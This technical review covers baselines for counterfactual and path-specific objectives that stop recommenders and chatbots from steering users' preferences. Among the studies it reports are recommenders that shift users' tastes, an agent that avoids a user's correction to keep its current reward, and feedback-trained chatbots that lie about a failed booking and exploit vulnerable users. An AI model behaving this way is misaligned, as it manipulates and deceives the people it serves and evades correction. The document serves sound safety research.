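The most reliable remedy is to estimate the user's tastes only from data recorded before the agent acts, so that no later click can change the estimate. In a long session, the data must end before the first action that the objective covers, or an early post could still affect the estimate used for a later score. This remedy loses the information in later clicks. In the leading-display example, it leaves every user's estimate at 0.50 and gives up the 0.075 that a correct model could have gained from the clicks. New users may have no earlier data.

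Designers can instead fit the human model to *held-out users*, whom the agent never serves. Depending on the baseline, this small group could see random posts or posts chosen by an older recommender. The agent cannot shape their clicks directly, but it may still influence them through their friends or through what publishers choose to produce. The estimate also describes people like the user rather than this particular user, unless the model takes in the user's own clicks, which lets the agent influence the prediction again.

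Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related method called context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different population of users at every step. If each recommender eventually returns to its old users, it can still benefit from having changed them, so swapping weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it. They also discuss decoupled approval, in which the agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took. This stops the agent from collecting the reward for an action that corrupts its own feedback.

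An agent can still influence the predictions of a model with frozen weights if the model takes the current session as input. Carroll and colleagues finish training their networks before the recommender starts to learn, but the estimate still changes with every click. Simulated users with fixed weights also respond to what the agent writes. To prevent this influence, designers have to fix the prediction for each user, or at least make it depend only on things the agent cannot affect. A fixed prediction slowly goes out of date, and each update is another chance for the agent's past actions to influence it.

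An uncertainty penalty, such as the cautious rule of using the lowest prediction among several models, can also limit steering. If the designers add the correct model to the mistaken one, the leading display produces an average of 0.48, so it is no longer a useful way to raise the estimate. But if the second model assumes that 30 per cent of non-fans click, the average is still 0.59. The penalty works only if at least one model is roughly right about how people respond to the display.

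Penalizing the agent for a single model's uncertainty can even encourage steering. One measure of uncertainty about whether the user was a fan is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability. After the leading display, this measure falls from 0.25 to an average of 0.14 in the mistaken model, but only to 0.22 in the correct one. An agent penalized for uncertainty would therefore have another reason to show the display.

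Unriggability also suggests a test that does not require knowing users' true tastes. Designers can show the leading display to a random half of users and an ordinary post to the rest. The two groups had the same original tastes on average, so a correct model should give them the same average estimate. With 1,000 users in each group, a gap between 0.64 and 0.50 would be far too large to be due to chance. The test would not detect a display that swapped the estimates for fans and non-fans, as in the chess example, because the average would stay the same.

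## Comparing baselines: no action, random actions, an earlier policy and a frozen state

Each baseline defines a different counterfactual human, so even an agent that cannot influence the prediction may act on a prediction about the wrong one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that any claim that a system has influenced someone requires a baseline, and uses how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Farquhar and colleagues let designers pick a policy they trust, write a rule for how the person changes, or hold the person's state fixed.

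### How the errors grow with time

Suppose that designers want to know how likely a user is to click a gardening post. Without any recommender, the probability would be 0.30 today and would rise by 0.005 a week, because the user has just moved to a house with a garden. A year of recommendations has raised today's figure to 0.40. In this invented example, past influence doesn't fade. From now on, random posts would add 0.002 a week to the natural rise, and the older recommender would add 0.005. If the designers care about the person who never had a recommender, the target errors are:

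| Baseline | Today | After 20 weeks | After 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender never deployed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No action from today | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random posts from today | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Older recommender continues | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Taste frozen today | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

Every baseline that starts from today's user includes the past year's influence. Random posts and the older recommender then add more. Freezing the user's taste leaves out its natural rise, and after 20 weeks this error happens to cancel the error from past influence. After 40 weeks the total error is as large as at the start, but in the opposite direction.

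Estimation error also grows as the forecast gets longer. Suppose that the designers' estimate of the average weekly change is off by $s$, and that the user's taste also moves unpredictably by about $\sigma$ each week. After $t$ weeks, the typical error of the forecast is

$$\sqrt{(st)^2 + \sigma^2 t}.$$

A mistake about the average change grows in proportion to time, while the unpredictable changes partly cancel. With $s = 0.004$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the typical error is about 0.04 after four weeks and 0.20 after forty. Data on more users would reduce $s$, but would reduce $\sigma$ only if they also revealed why individual users change.

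### No action

"No action" can mean that the agent was never deployed or that it is present but does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an early proposal used the first as its baseline. Later work uses the second, although an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For a video app, the first baseline is a person who spends the evening some other way, and the second is a person who opens the app, finds an empty page and perhaps goes to a competitor. Neither baseline shows how the person would behave with a service that doesn't try to steer them, which may be the comparison the designers had in mind.

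The second reading may also be undefined. A search engine has to put some result first, and listing the results alphabetically is still an action that affects what people read.

Inaction can be a bad baseline even when it is well defined. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add that such an agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the baseline already includes a crash. A health app that reminds a patient to take their tablets could have a similar problem. If the patient would have given up the treatment without reminders, a path-specific objective with this baseline would choose messages for someone who has stopped taking tablets, even though the real patient still takes them.

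Both of these papers concern *impact penalties*, which reduce an agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. The same bad baseline causes different faults under a penalty and under a path-specific objective. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so several of the penalties count the intact vase as a departure from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a tutor with such a penalty could gain by making its student forget a lesson. A path-specific objective that treated the student's knowledge as delicate would reward neither forgetting nor teaching, because it would score every lesson as if the student had learned nothing.

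Data on people under the no-action baseline are scarce. Non-users have chosen not to use the service, so they probably differ from users in other ways. Researchers can pay some users to stop using the service, but those users then see no posts to click on. The designers have to infer these users' tastes from surveys or from what they do elsewhere, and they need a second model to turn this evidence into predicted clicks.

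The forecast is hardest if the baseline is a world in which the service never existed. This baseline removes the target error in the gardening example, but only if the designers can subtract a year of influence that nobody measured. Lindner and colleagues warn that many real environments are chaotic, so a small change soon makes the world with the agent fundamentally different from the world without it. For example, spending ten minutes less on an app one evening could lead a user to meet someone who introduces them to gardening. Forecasting broad interests instead of particular clicks reduces this problem, but Lindner and colleagues point out that small changes can eventually affect coarse descriptions too. A score based on individual posts also still requires detailed forecasts.

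### The baseline has to produce feedback

A baseline for a counterfactual reward function must also lead the person to reveal what they want. The grid of rocks and diamonds that Everitt and colleagues designed shows why. At each step the agent receives

$$\theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}),$$

where each $\theta$ is either 1 or −1. The settings start by rewarding rocks, a visit to the user corrects them to 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and stepping on a tile flips one of them.

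If the safe policy were to stand still, nobody would correct the settings under that policy. An agent that predicted this perfectly would therefore push rocks into the goal area. Two rocks would earn it 2 at every step, while the user's intended reward function would give −2. Since the prediction has no error, the failure comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

Everitt and colleagues' safe policy goes to the user and stays there, so it prompts the correction without touching the tiles. A random walk might also reach the user, but it might then step on the tiles, so the result would depend on its path. If the baseline were an earlier agent that had learned to use the tiles, the counterfactual reward function could reward both rocks and diamonds.

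Everitt and colleagues say that the safe policy should influence the reward function as little as possible. By itself, this requirement would favour standing still, which has no influence. The safe policy has to bring about the user's correction while avoiding any other influence, and designers can separate the two only if they already know which changes count as corrections. That is easy on the grid, where the user always gives the right answer. It is harder for a recommender that asks users what they want, because it has to choose its questions and their wording can affect the answers.

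### Random actions

Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate how preferences would develop "naturally". Their ideal is a user who can directly access all content, process all of it, and fully control how their own preferences change. No such user exists to provide data. A random recommender does not choose content to steer users, and they treat it as roughly equivalent to having no recommender.

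A random feed still influences people, and its influence depends on how the designers draw the posts, so two random baselines can be very different. Suppose a library contains 1,000 posts on ten topics, and 700 of the posts are about football. If the recommender picks a post at random, it shows football 70 per cent of the time. If it first picks a topic at random, it shows football 10 per cent of the time. Now suppose every football post raises a user's chance of clicking the next one by 0.001. After 600 posts, the first method has raised that chance by 0.42 on average, and the second by 0.06.

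Simulations show the same kind of influence. Farquhar and colleagues simulated users who grow more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their tastes. Carroll and colleagues simulated users who adapt their preferences to the content they expect to see later. Random feeds moved these users towards different tastes than engagement-maximising recommenders did.

Random feeds provide unusually clean data for short periods, because the designers know how likely each post was to be shown and a user's existing tastes don't affect which posts the user sees first. But people may not put up with a random feed for long. If 5 per cent of the remaining users gave up each day, only 21 per cent would be left after 30 days, and these would probably be unusually patient or easy to please. The estimation error is therefore small for a single session but grows for forecasts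 of a month or a year.

A company could keep more users by randomizing only one post in twenty, but the data wouldn't show how tastes develop when the whole feed is random.

### An earlier policy

Designers usually know most about people who have used an earlier version of their own recommender. Logs of long sessions help them predict the tastes people would have under that baseline, and they can check their forecasts by keeping a small group of users on the old version. The human model must still combine those tastes with posts the new agent would choose.

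Farquhar and colleagues call a policy baseline the most principled of their three options, provided that designers trust the policy and can simulate its effects well. They also require that the baseline not depend on the policy being trained, because otherwise the usual guarantees that training will converge would not apply. Designers therefore have to use a fixed earlier version of the policy.

An earlier policy provides better data, but using it as the baseline makes the old recommender's influence part of the standard. In the gardening example, this baseline's target error triples in 40 weeks because the old recommender has already influenced the user and would continue to do so under this baseline. At the end of that period, even a perfect forecast would give a click probability of 0.80, compared with 0.50 if the user had had no recommender.

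The error can grow faster if the designers reset the baseline at each release and compare each new version with the one before. Suppose each of twelve releases raises users' interest in a topic by 0.03 more than its predecessor would have. If the designers investigate only differences above 0.05, they will never investigate, although the total change is 0.36. Each release is scored on the tastes its predecessor would have produced, so it gets no credit for its own influence. But the next release gets credit for serving the tastes that this influence created.

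*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), a paper on side effects, introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. This removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, because the rescue is compared with inaction only once. But the effects of the agent's earlier actions become part of the baseline. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. Doing nothing would then leave the door open, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Similarly, the influence that one release has on its users becomes part of the baseline for the next release.

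Designers can avoid this by keeping the first release as the permanent baseline. The target error then no longer includes the influence of later releases, but the estimation error grows as the topics, users and competing services change over several years and the old logs go out of date. Keeping some users on the first release would provide fresh data. Even then, an old recommender choosing among new posts may behave in ways that its designers never saw when they decided to trust it.

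Regular resets can give an agent that plans beyond the next one an incentive to influence people now. If today's influence will become part of next month's baseline, the agent gains nothing from it now but can gain from it next month. To remove this incentive, designers would have to end the agent's reward period before each reset or keep the same baseline throughout.

In a comment on the post about the open door, Alex Turner suggests replacing inaction with a deliberately "dumber" trained policy, to capture what should normally happen. In the same discussion, Krakovna says a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen. A path-specific objective needs a baseline that does both, so designers must be able to predict the baseline policy's effects and be willing to treat its effects on people as legitimate. The fact that a policy is an earlier version is good evidence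 only that its effects are predictable.

### A hand-written rule

Where designers can't simulate a whole policy, Farquhar and colleagues suggest writing a rule for how the delicate state changes. They call this a *state baseline*, and their table of options compares it with the other two:

| Option | Value used for the delicate state | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A draw from the states that a trusted policy would produce | The designers can simulate the whole system well |
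| State baseline | A draw from a rule based on the present state | The designers know how the state tends to change naturally |
| Fixed state | The present value | The designers can record the state and expect little change |

In the simulated recommender, the rule slightly increases each user's interest in their favourite type of article at every step. This is easy to compute and doesn't require the designers to describe a feed that would produce the change. But small errors at each step can add up to a large one. If a user's interest would stay the same and the rule adds 0.002 at each step, the prediction is off by 0.20 after 100 steps.

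Whether this is a target error or an estimation error depends on what the rule is for. If the rule approximates the person under some policy, the designers can run that policy and measure the estimation error. If the rule itself is the baseline, they only have to estimate the starting state, and almost all of the error is target error. A rule can also describe a person whom no feed would produce, and then no experiment could create the comparison.

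Like a learned prediction, the rule must not depend on the agent's actions. If predicted interest in a topic rises with the number of articles the user has read about it, the designers have to count only articles read before the session. Otherwise, the agent could raise the predicted interest by showing more articles on that topic.

### A frozen state

Freezing a person's tastes at their present value avoids forecasting. The only estimation error comes from measuring those tastes today, so it stays constant. The target error grows over time because people change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

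Suppose the user in Holtman's example watches a documentary after the freeze and comes to love pandas. They would click all five panda posts, but the frozen model still scores those posts below the cat posts. The agent therefore shows cats and loses about four clicks in one session by ignoring a natural change.

A frozen state can nevertheless be a better guess than a forecast. Suppose that the designers care about the person left alone from today, whose taste changes by an average of $n$ a week. After $t$ weeks, the typical error of the frozen value is

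$$\sqrt{(nt)^2 + \sigma^2 t}.$$

Freezing the state produces a smaller error than forecasting whenever $n$, the rate of change, is smaller than $s$, the designers' error in estimating that rate, regardless of the length of the period. In the gardening example, where $n$ is 0.005, forecasting is slightly better if $s$ is 0.004, but freezing is better if $s$ is 0.01. Designers should therefore forecast a change only if their error in estimating its rate is smaller than the rate itself.

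Impact penalties that use the *starting state* as their baseline make the same mistake about natural change, with worse results. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, so two of the three types of penalty they tested led the agent to take the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is removing the dish, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, and the agents with these two penalties scored 0. When Turner and colleagues gave their own method a starting-state baseline, the agent similarly blocked a pallet on its way to a person.

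The third type of penalty in the restaurant used the same bad baseline but did no harm. It measured how hard it would be to return to the starting state, which was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choice. A bad baseline, like a biased model, changes behaviour only if its effect differs between actions.

A path-specific objective doesn't penalise change, so a frozen state gives the agent no reason to stop a user from watching the documentary. The agent can gain such a reason if the designers periodically measure the user's tastes again. Everitt and colleagues study agents that judge future states by their current reward function, a method that Farquhar and colleagues classify as a fixed-state baseline. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that plans as if its current reward function will last neither seeks out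 nor avoids the user. It passes the user on its way, is corrected and gathers diamonds. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later actions avoids the user and gathers rocks, because its current reward function favours them.

A recommender that plans for the next measurement could similarly have an incentive to keep a user's tastes as they are. Designers can prevent this by having the recommender ignore future measurements when it plans. It then makes plans that it will later abandon, which may make it less efficient.

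### Why an experiment cannot validate its own baseline

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline in the side-effects literature as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Using the starting state assumes that people have already arranged the world as they want it. Using inaction from the start assumes that processes already under way will do so. Using stepwise inaction assumes that people will keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. If a designer applied these assumptions to tastes, they would trust, respectively, the user's present tastes, the tastes the user would develop without the agent, or the tastes the user develops while living with it. More data on users would not show which of these to trust.

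An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues shows how the choice of baseline can determine the result. An agent on a small grid plays a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money earns 10 if banking is the right career, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is. Every step costs 0.1. Each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, whatever the other recommends. The father is nearer, so asking him and then going to the chosen career takes three steps, while asking the mother takes five.

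The standard agent accepts the advice of whichever parent it asks first, so it asks the father. The default policy is to go straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent follows the advice she would have given under that policy. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's advice as correct. The counterfactual agent then earns 9.5 if she recommends banking and 0.5 if she recommends medicine, for an average of 5.0.

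The standard agent believes that it earns an average of 5.2. But the father agrees with the mother only half the time. When they disagree, the standard agent goes to the wrong career and earns nothing to offset its three steps. Its true average over the four equally likely pairs of answers is

$$\frac{9.7 + 0.7 - 0.3 - 0.3}{4} = 2.45.$$

Now suppose that the father is right. The standard agent always asks him, so its true average is 5.2. The counterfactual agent still asks the mother, and its average is

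$$\frac{9.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5}{4} = 2.25.$$

| Whose advice is correct | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother's | 5.0 | 2.45 |
| The father's | 2.25 | 5.2 |

The behaviour of the two agents is the same in both rows. The counterfactual agent wins the published comparison because the policy that defines its baseline also defines the right answer. If the designers thought the mother was right with probability $q$, the counterfactual agent would have the higher expected reward only when

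$$5.0q + 2.25(1-q) > 2.45q + 5.2(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 0.54. The experiment can't tell them what $q$ is.

Another of Armstrong and colleagues' tests doesn't depend on this choice, because both parents would recommend medicine, and both agents know it. The standard agent avoids asking, because it then remains officially uncertain and can count half of the banker's reward. It goes to the money and expects 4.9, but its true reward is −0.1. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9, which is an advantage whichever parent is right. The test shows that a counterfactual baseline can stop an agent from avoiding information, but not that asking the mother is a good baseline.

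Designers can look for similar agreement among their own baselines. The choice among three baselines doesn't matter if a recommender would pick the same posts for the user as they are today, as they would be after a random feed, and as they would be after using the old version. If the posts differ, the designers must decide which of these people to serve. The check can't find an error that all the baselines share, such as an influence from before any of them begins.

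Carroll and colleagues hedge between baselines by giving equal weight to the user's current preferences, their initial ones and those they would have had under random recommendations. The data can't determine these weights, so choosing them is a further judgment.

The table assumes that the designers want to serve the person who would have existed without the recommender. A different aim would change the target errors but not the estimation errors.

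| Baseline | Person it describes | Available data | Target error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never deployed | Someone who never had the service | Non-users, who differ from users | None | Largest, and grows with the period of past use |
| No action from today | A user whose service stops | Switch-off experiments, without clicks | Past influence, unless it fades | Grows with the length of the forecast |
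| Random actions | A user with an unselective feed | Short randomised trials | Past influence plus the growing effect of the random mix | Small for one session, then grows as users leave |
| Earlier policy, kept fixed | A user of one old version | Old logs and any users still on that version | Past influence plus the old version's continuing influence | Small at first, then grows as the logs age |
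| Earlier policy, reset at each release | A user of the previous version | Recent logs | Accumulates the influence of every release | Usually the smallest of the forecasts |
| Hand-written rule | Whoever the rule describes | Expert knowledge and today's measurements | Past influence plus any mistake in the rule, which builds up | Only measurement error if the rule is itself the baseline |
| Frozen state | The user as they are today | Today's measurements | Past influence, minus natural change since the freeze | Only measurement error, which stays constant |

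## Simulated recommender experiments where the true preferences are known

Programmers write the rules by which simulated users' tastes change, so they can compare a prediction of the counterfactual human with the truth. Two studies from 2022 used such users to test objectives that hold tastes at a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues took the baseline tastes directly from the simulator, so their experiment tests the objective but not the prediction. Carroll and colleagues trained a human model to infer tastes from clicks, and measured how far its errors distorted the scores of different recommenders.

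### Baseline tastes taken from the simulator

Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation that David Krueger and colleagues built to study recommenders that change their own audience. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, with a click probability for each pairing. At every step, the simulator draws some users, a recommender picks an article type for each, and every click earns a reward of 1. Users who click become more loyal, so the simulator draws their type more often. Users also grow more interested in whatever they see.

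The recommenders are small neural networks that run in 20 environments for 2,000 steps and gradually learn what users like. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This copying favours networks that have made their users more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which networks to copy. They computed this score with users' tastes held at one of three baselines. The first froze tastes at their starting values, the second used a hand-written rule that slightly raised each user's interest in their favourite topic, and the third used the tastes users would have after uniformly random recommendations.

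Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, though the random-policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. The recommendations stayed about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Users' loyalty changed as quickly as it had without the objective. The designers wanted this because they considered it fair for a recommender to win loyalty through good service.

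The baselines may have performed alike because they usually rank the same topic as a user's favourite. Suppose a user starts with a click probability of 0.30 for football and 0.20 for cooking. Freezing keeps those values, the hand-written rule might raise football to 0.35, and random articles might raise both by about 0.03. A network that shows football scores higher than one that shows cooking under every baseline. Scoring by actual clicks could reverse that order if a network had shown so much cooking that users now clicked on it 40 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the choice among baselines, and that choice matters more when people's tastes would change direction on their own.

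Some drift remained under every method, and even random recommendations caused some. Tastes move faster when users see the same topic repeatedly, and an accurate recommender repeats the topics that users like. Context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but later made the networks more accurate and led to more drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to influence users doesn't guarantee safety when ordinary good recommendations change people.

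### Inferring tastes from clicks

Carroll and colleagues represent each taste and item of content as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposite directions. Users start with tastes near 130 degrees. They choose from a *slate*, a mix of content types, by the logit rule with its share term and consistency parameter $\beta$.

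Users expect future feeds to resemble the most common content in their latest feed, and their tastes shift towards those they expect future feeds to satisfy. They also choose more consistently in some parts of the circle. This consistency, measured by $\beta$, peaks at 80 degrees and has a much higher peak at 270 degrees. Random slates move most users towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moves them towards 270 degrees, almost the opposite direction, because users who choose more consistently pick content they value more.

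The human model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It takes the slates and choices so far and produces a probability distribution over the user's tastes $u$. The choice rule then turns that distribution into a prediction of the next choice $x$ from the slate $s$:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_u P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\; P(u \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}).$$

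Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. The network never receives the true tastes, so the same method could run on real logs. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 sessions of ten steps each, using 7,500 for training and the rest for testing.

On the test sessions, the model estimated users' initial and next tastes almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules for how tastes change. It did somewhat worse at predicting the tastes that particular users would have had under the random recommender. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because the prediction relies on an imperfect estimate of the user's initial tastes and concerns a different policy from the one that produced the data.

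The data nevertheless covered the random baseline well. In half of the sessions, the old recommender showed the random recommender's slate 80 per cent of the time, so about 540 of these sessions ($5{,}000 \times 0.8^{10}$) should consist entirely of baseline slates. The users' initial tastes were also similar, with a standard deviation of only 20 degrees, so a forecast for the group would describe most individuals fairly well. Prediction would be harder for a company with varied users and no recent history of random recommendations.

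### True and estimated scores

In this experiment, *unpenalised* recommenders maximise engagement under users' current tastes. *Penalised* recommenders maximise the sum of three scores, which rate the user's choices by their current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The third score is closest to a path-specific objective, but it rates items that the real, influenced user chose, whereas a path-specific objective would also require predicting what the counterfactual user would have chosen.

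Carroll and colleagues scored each finished recommender twice, once with the true tastes and once with the human model's estimates. These are the results for two recommenders that learned by interacting with the simulator's users:

| Tastes used to value the choices | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
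| Initial | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Random baseline | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Total | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The penalised recommender loses about 30 per cent of the true engagement but scores far better under the other two sets of tastes. The human model overestimates the manipulative recommender's total by 2.58 and underestimates the penalised one's by 1.18. These errors shrink the gap between the totals from 9.72 to 5.96, but the penalised recommender still has the higher total.

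The human model is less reliable for measuring influence. Carroll and colleagues measure how far a recommender has shifted its users by subtracting the score under baseline tastes from the score under current tastes. For the manipulative recommender, the true shift from the random baseline is 8.58, but the estimate is 3.53. For the penalised recommender, the true shift is 0.71 and the estimate is 1.54. If designers had used these estimates to investigate any recommender with a shift above 4, they would have missed the manipulative one.

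Gaps in the data could explain part of this error. When the old recommender didn't show the random slate, it chose slates centred anywhere on the circle, so it almost never showed ten slates in a row near 270 degrees. A recommender that repeatedly shows such content produces sessions that the human model wasn't trained on. The recommender's influence on the user could also bias the estimate, if the model mistakes a new taste for an old one. The published scores don't separate these two causes.

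### Whether the ranking would survive stronger optimisation

The penalised recommender stays ahead because the errors favour the manipulative recommender by only $2.58 + 1.18 = 3.76$, much less than the true gap of 9.72. Errors of this size could reverse a closer comparison. For example, a penalised recommender that considers only the immediate step has a true total of 12.90. If the human model overrated it by 2.58, as it does the manipulative recommender, its estimated total would be 15.48, above the better recommender's 14.87.

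Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on users simulated by the human model, which gives the training process a chance to exploit the model's errors:

| Recommender | True total | Estimated total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised, trained on the simulator's users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 |
| Penalised, trained on the human model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the simulator's users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 2.58 |
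| Unpenalised, trained on the human model | 3.36 | 7.17 | 3.81 |

They report that the estimates preserve the relative order of the recommenders. This is true between penalised and unpenalised recommenders, but the two penalised ones swap places. The one trained on the human model has the higher estimated total, but its true total is lower, though only by 0.53. One would expect a swap in this direction, because training on a model favours behaviour that scores highly under that model.

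The same thing happens to a greater degree with the unpenalised recommenders' engagement under current tastes. The recommender trained on the human model has higher estimated engagement than the one trained on the simulator's users (6.49 against 5.58), but lower true engagement (6.40 against 7.49).

These reversals are modest, and the human model slightly underrates the penalised recommender that was trained on it. Training on the human model therefore did not produce a recommender that looked safe but was manipulative in this experiment. But the recommender could choose among only six slates, and each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop. A stronger optimiser with millions of possible slates would have many more chances to find one that the model overrates. The errors in the table are also largest for the recommenders that influence users most, so the model would be least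 reliable if a search reached such behaviour.

### A wrong choice rule

The scores above assume that the human model has the correct rule for turning tastes into choices. To test how much this assumption matters, Carroll and colleagues gave the model a wrong curve for how $\beta$ varies around the circle. Its estimates of users' tastes stayed close to those of the exact calculation. Larger errors in the curve made the estimates worse, though estimates of initial tastes seemed to worsen less than the others.

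A wrong rule also made the model worse at predicting choices. This warning sign may have worked partly because every taste in the simulation has the same strength. Suppose that a slate contains equal amounts of a perfect match for the user and its opposite. The user picks the match with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta}},$$

which is 0.88 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.9997 if $\beta$ is 4. A model that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 cannot predict a probability above 0.88, whatever taste it infers, so its predictions will visibly fail for a very consistent user. Real tastes vary in strength, so a model could fit the same choices with a stronger taste and give no warning.

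The test was also narrow. The wrong rule changed only $\beta$ and kept the logit formula and the term for each item's share of the slate. Carroll and colleagues checked how well the model estimated tastes under the wrong rule, but did not report whether a penalised recommender trained with that rule would still avoid manipulation.

Research on search rankings treats the same assumption as a safety risk. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that guarantees a new ranking will be at least as good as the current one, but only if users click as the assumed model predicts. It also introduces PRPO, whose guarantee does not depend on how users behave. The assumption is harder to drop from a path-specific objective, because the score depends on what a user with different tastes would click.

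### Influence that remains with perfect knowledge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* classifies both 2022 methods as "natural shifts reward" objectives, which value each outcome by the tastes the person would have had if the system had done nothing. The paper compares this type of objective with seven others in small examples where how tastes change is fully known, and finds that all eight either permit unwanted influence or make the system too cautious.

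In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then come to hate the life. If the assistant did nothing, Derek would keep his dream, so under the objective a poet's life is scored by that dream. The assistant therefore pushes him to become a poet and to remain one even though he is miserable. It predicts the counterfactual Derek perfectly, and the harm comes from giving no weight to how the real Derek now feels.

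### Language models as simulated users

Later experiments simulate conversations instead of clicks, with language models playing the users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot to win approval from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot learned to say that it had booked a ticket when the booking tool had failed and the user could not see the failure. In another, it learned to encourage users to take harmful actions that they were unsure about, because users who took them had a good experience at first and rated its later messages more highly.

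In a task modelled on therapy, only 2 per cent of users were easy to exploit. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, but behaved well with everyone else. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using other language models to filter out bad conversations. Both had limited effects, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

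A path-specific objective would suit some of these tasks better than others. Holding the user's belief about the booking at its baseline would remove the reward for lying about it. Calculating the reward as if the user had not taken the harmful action would remove the reward for encouraging that action. But the vulnerable users in the therapy task already want encouragement before the chatbot replies, so an objective that accurately predicted the uninfluenced user would still reward the harmful answer.

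Because these users are rare, a human model's errors about them are also hard to see. Suppose that 10 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of vulnerable ones would approve of a harmful reply. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, the overall approval rate is 11.6 per cent. A model that ignored vulnerability and predicted 10 per cent for everyone would underestimate the overall rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but would underestimate the rate among the vulnerable users, whom the chatbot targets, by 80 points.

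Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalised a chatbot for making a listener's beliefs less accurate. In their main training task, the chatbot plays a seller who tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. If $\phi$ lists the true features of the house, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's $n$ messages, the penalty is

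$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big).$$

The buyer's initial beliefs are a kind of frozen baseline. But this objective gives the seller a reason to control the buyer's beliefs by making them more accurate, whereas a path-specific objective would remove any reason to control them. The method works for facts about a house because the designers know the truth, but they have no equivalent of $\phi$ for someone's tastes.

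After training, the seller scored 0.11 on this measure, 77.6 per cent lower than the 0.49 scored by a standard instruction-trained version of the same model. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Abdulhai and colleagues used a language model to estimate the buyer's beliefs, and they used the same measure for training and evaluation, so some of the improvement could come from messages that mislead the estimator. The measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human judgements of deception in 60 conversations, but agreement on existing conversations doesn't establish that it stays accurate after a chatbot has trained against it.

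Other methods forecast consequences instead of predicting an uninfluenced person. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see simulated future outcomes before they judge an AI's advice. Training on these judgments left users better off than training on immediate feedback, both in three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people. *MONA* adds a reward for the overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. These forecasts can also be wrong, but designers can compare them with what happens after the agent acts.

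### Simulated users who meet a new agent

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users still behave like people when the agent changes. Developers often label each recorded conversation after it ends, for example as "frustrated user", and train a simulator to reproduce conversations with a given label. But the old agent may have caused the frustration, so a simulator trained on that label can produce angry messages even when a new agent gives perfect answers.

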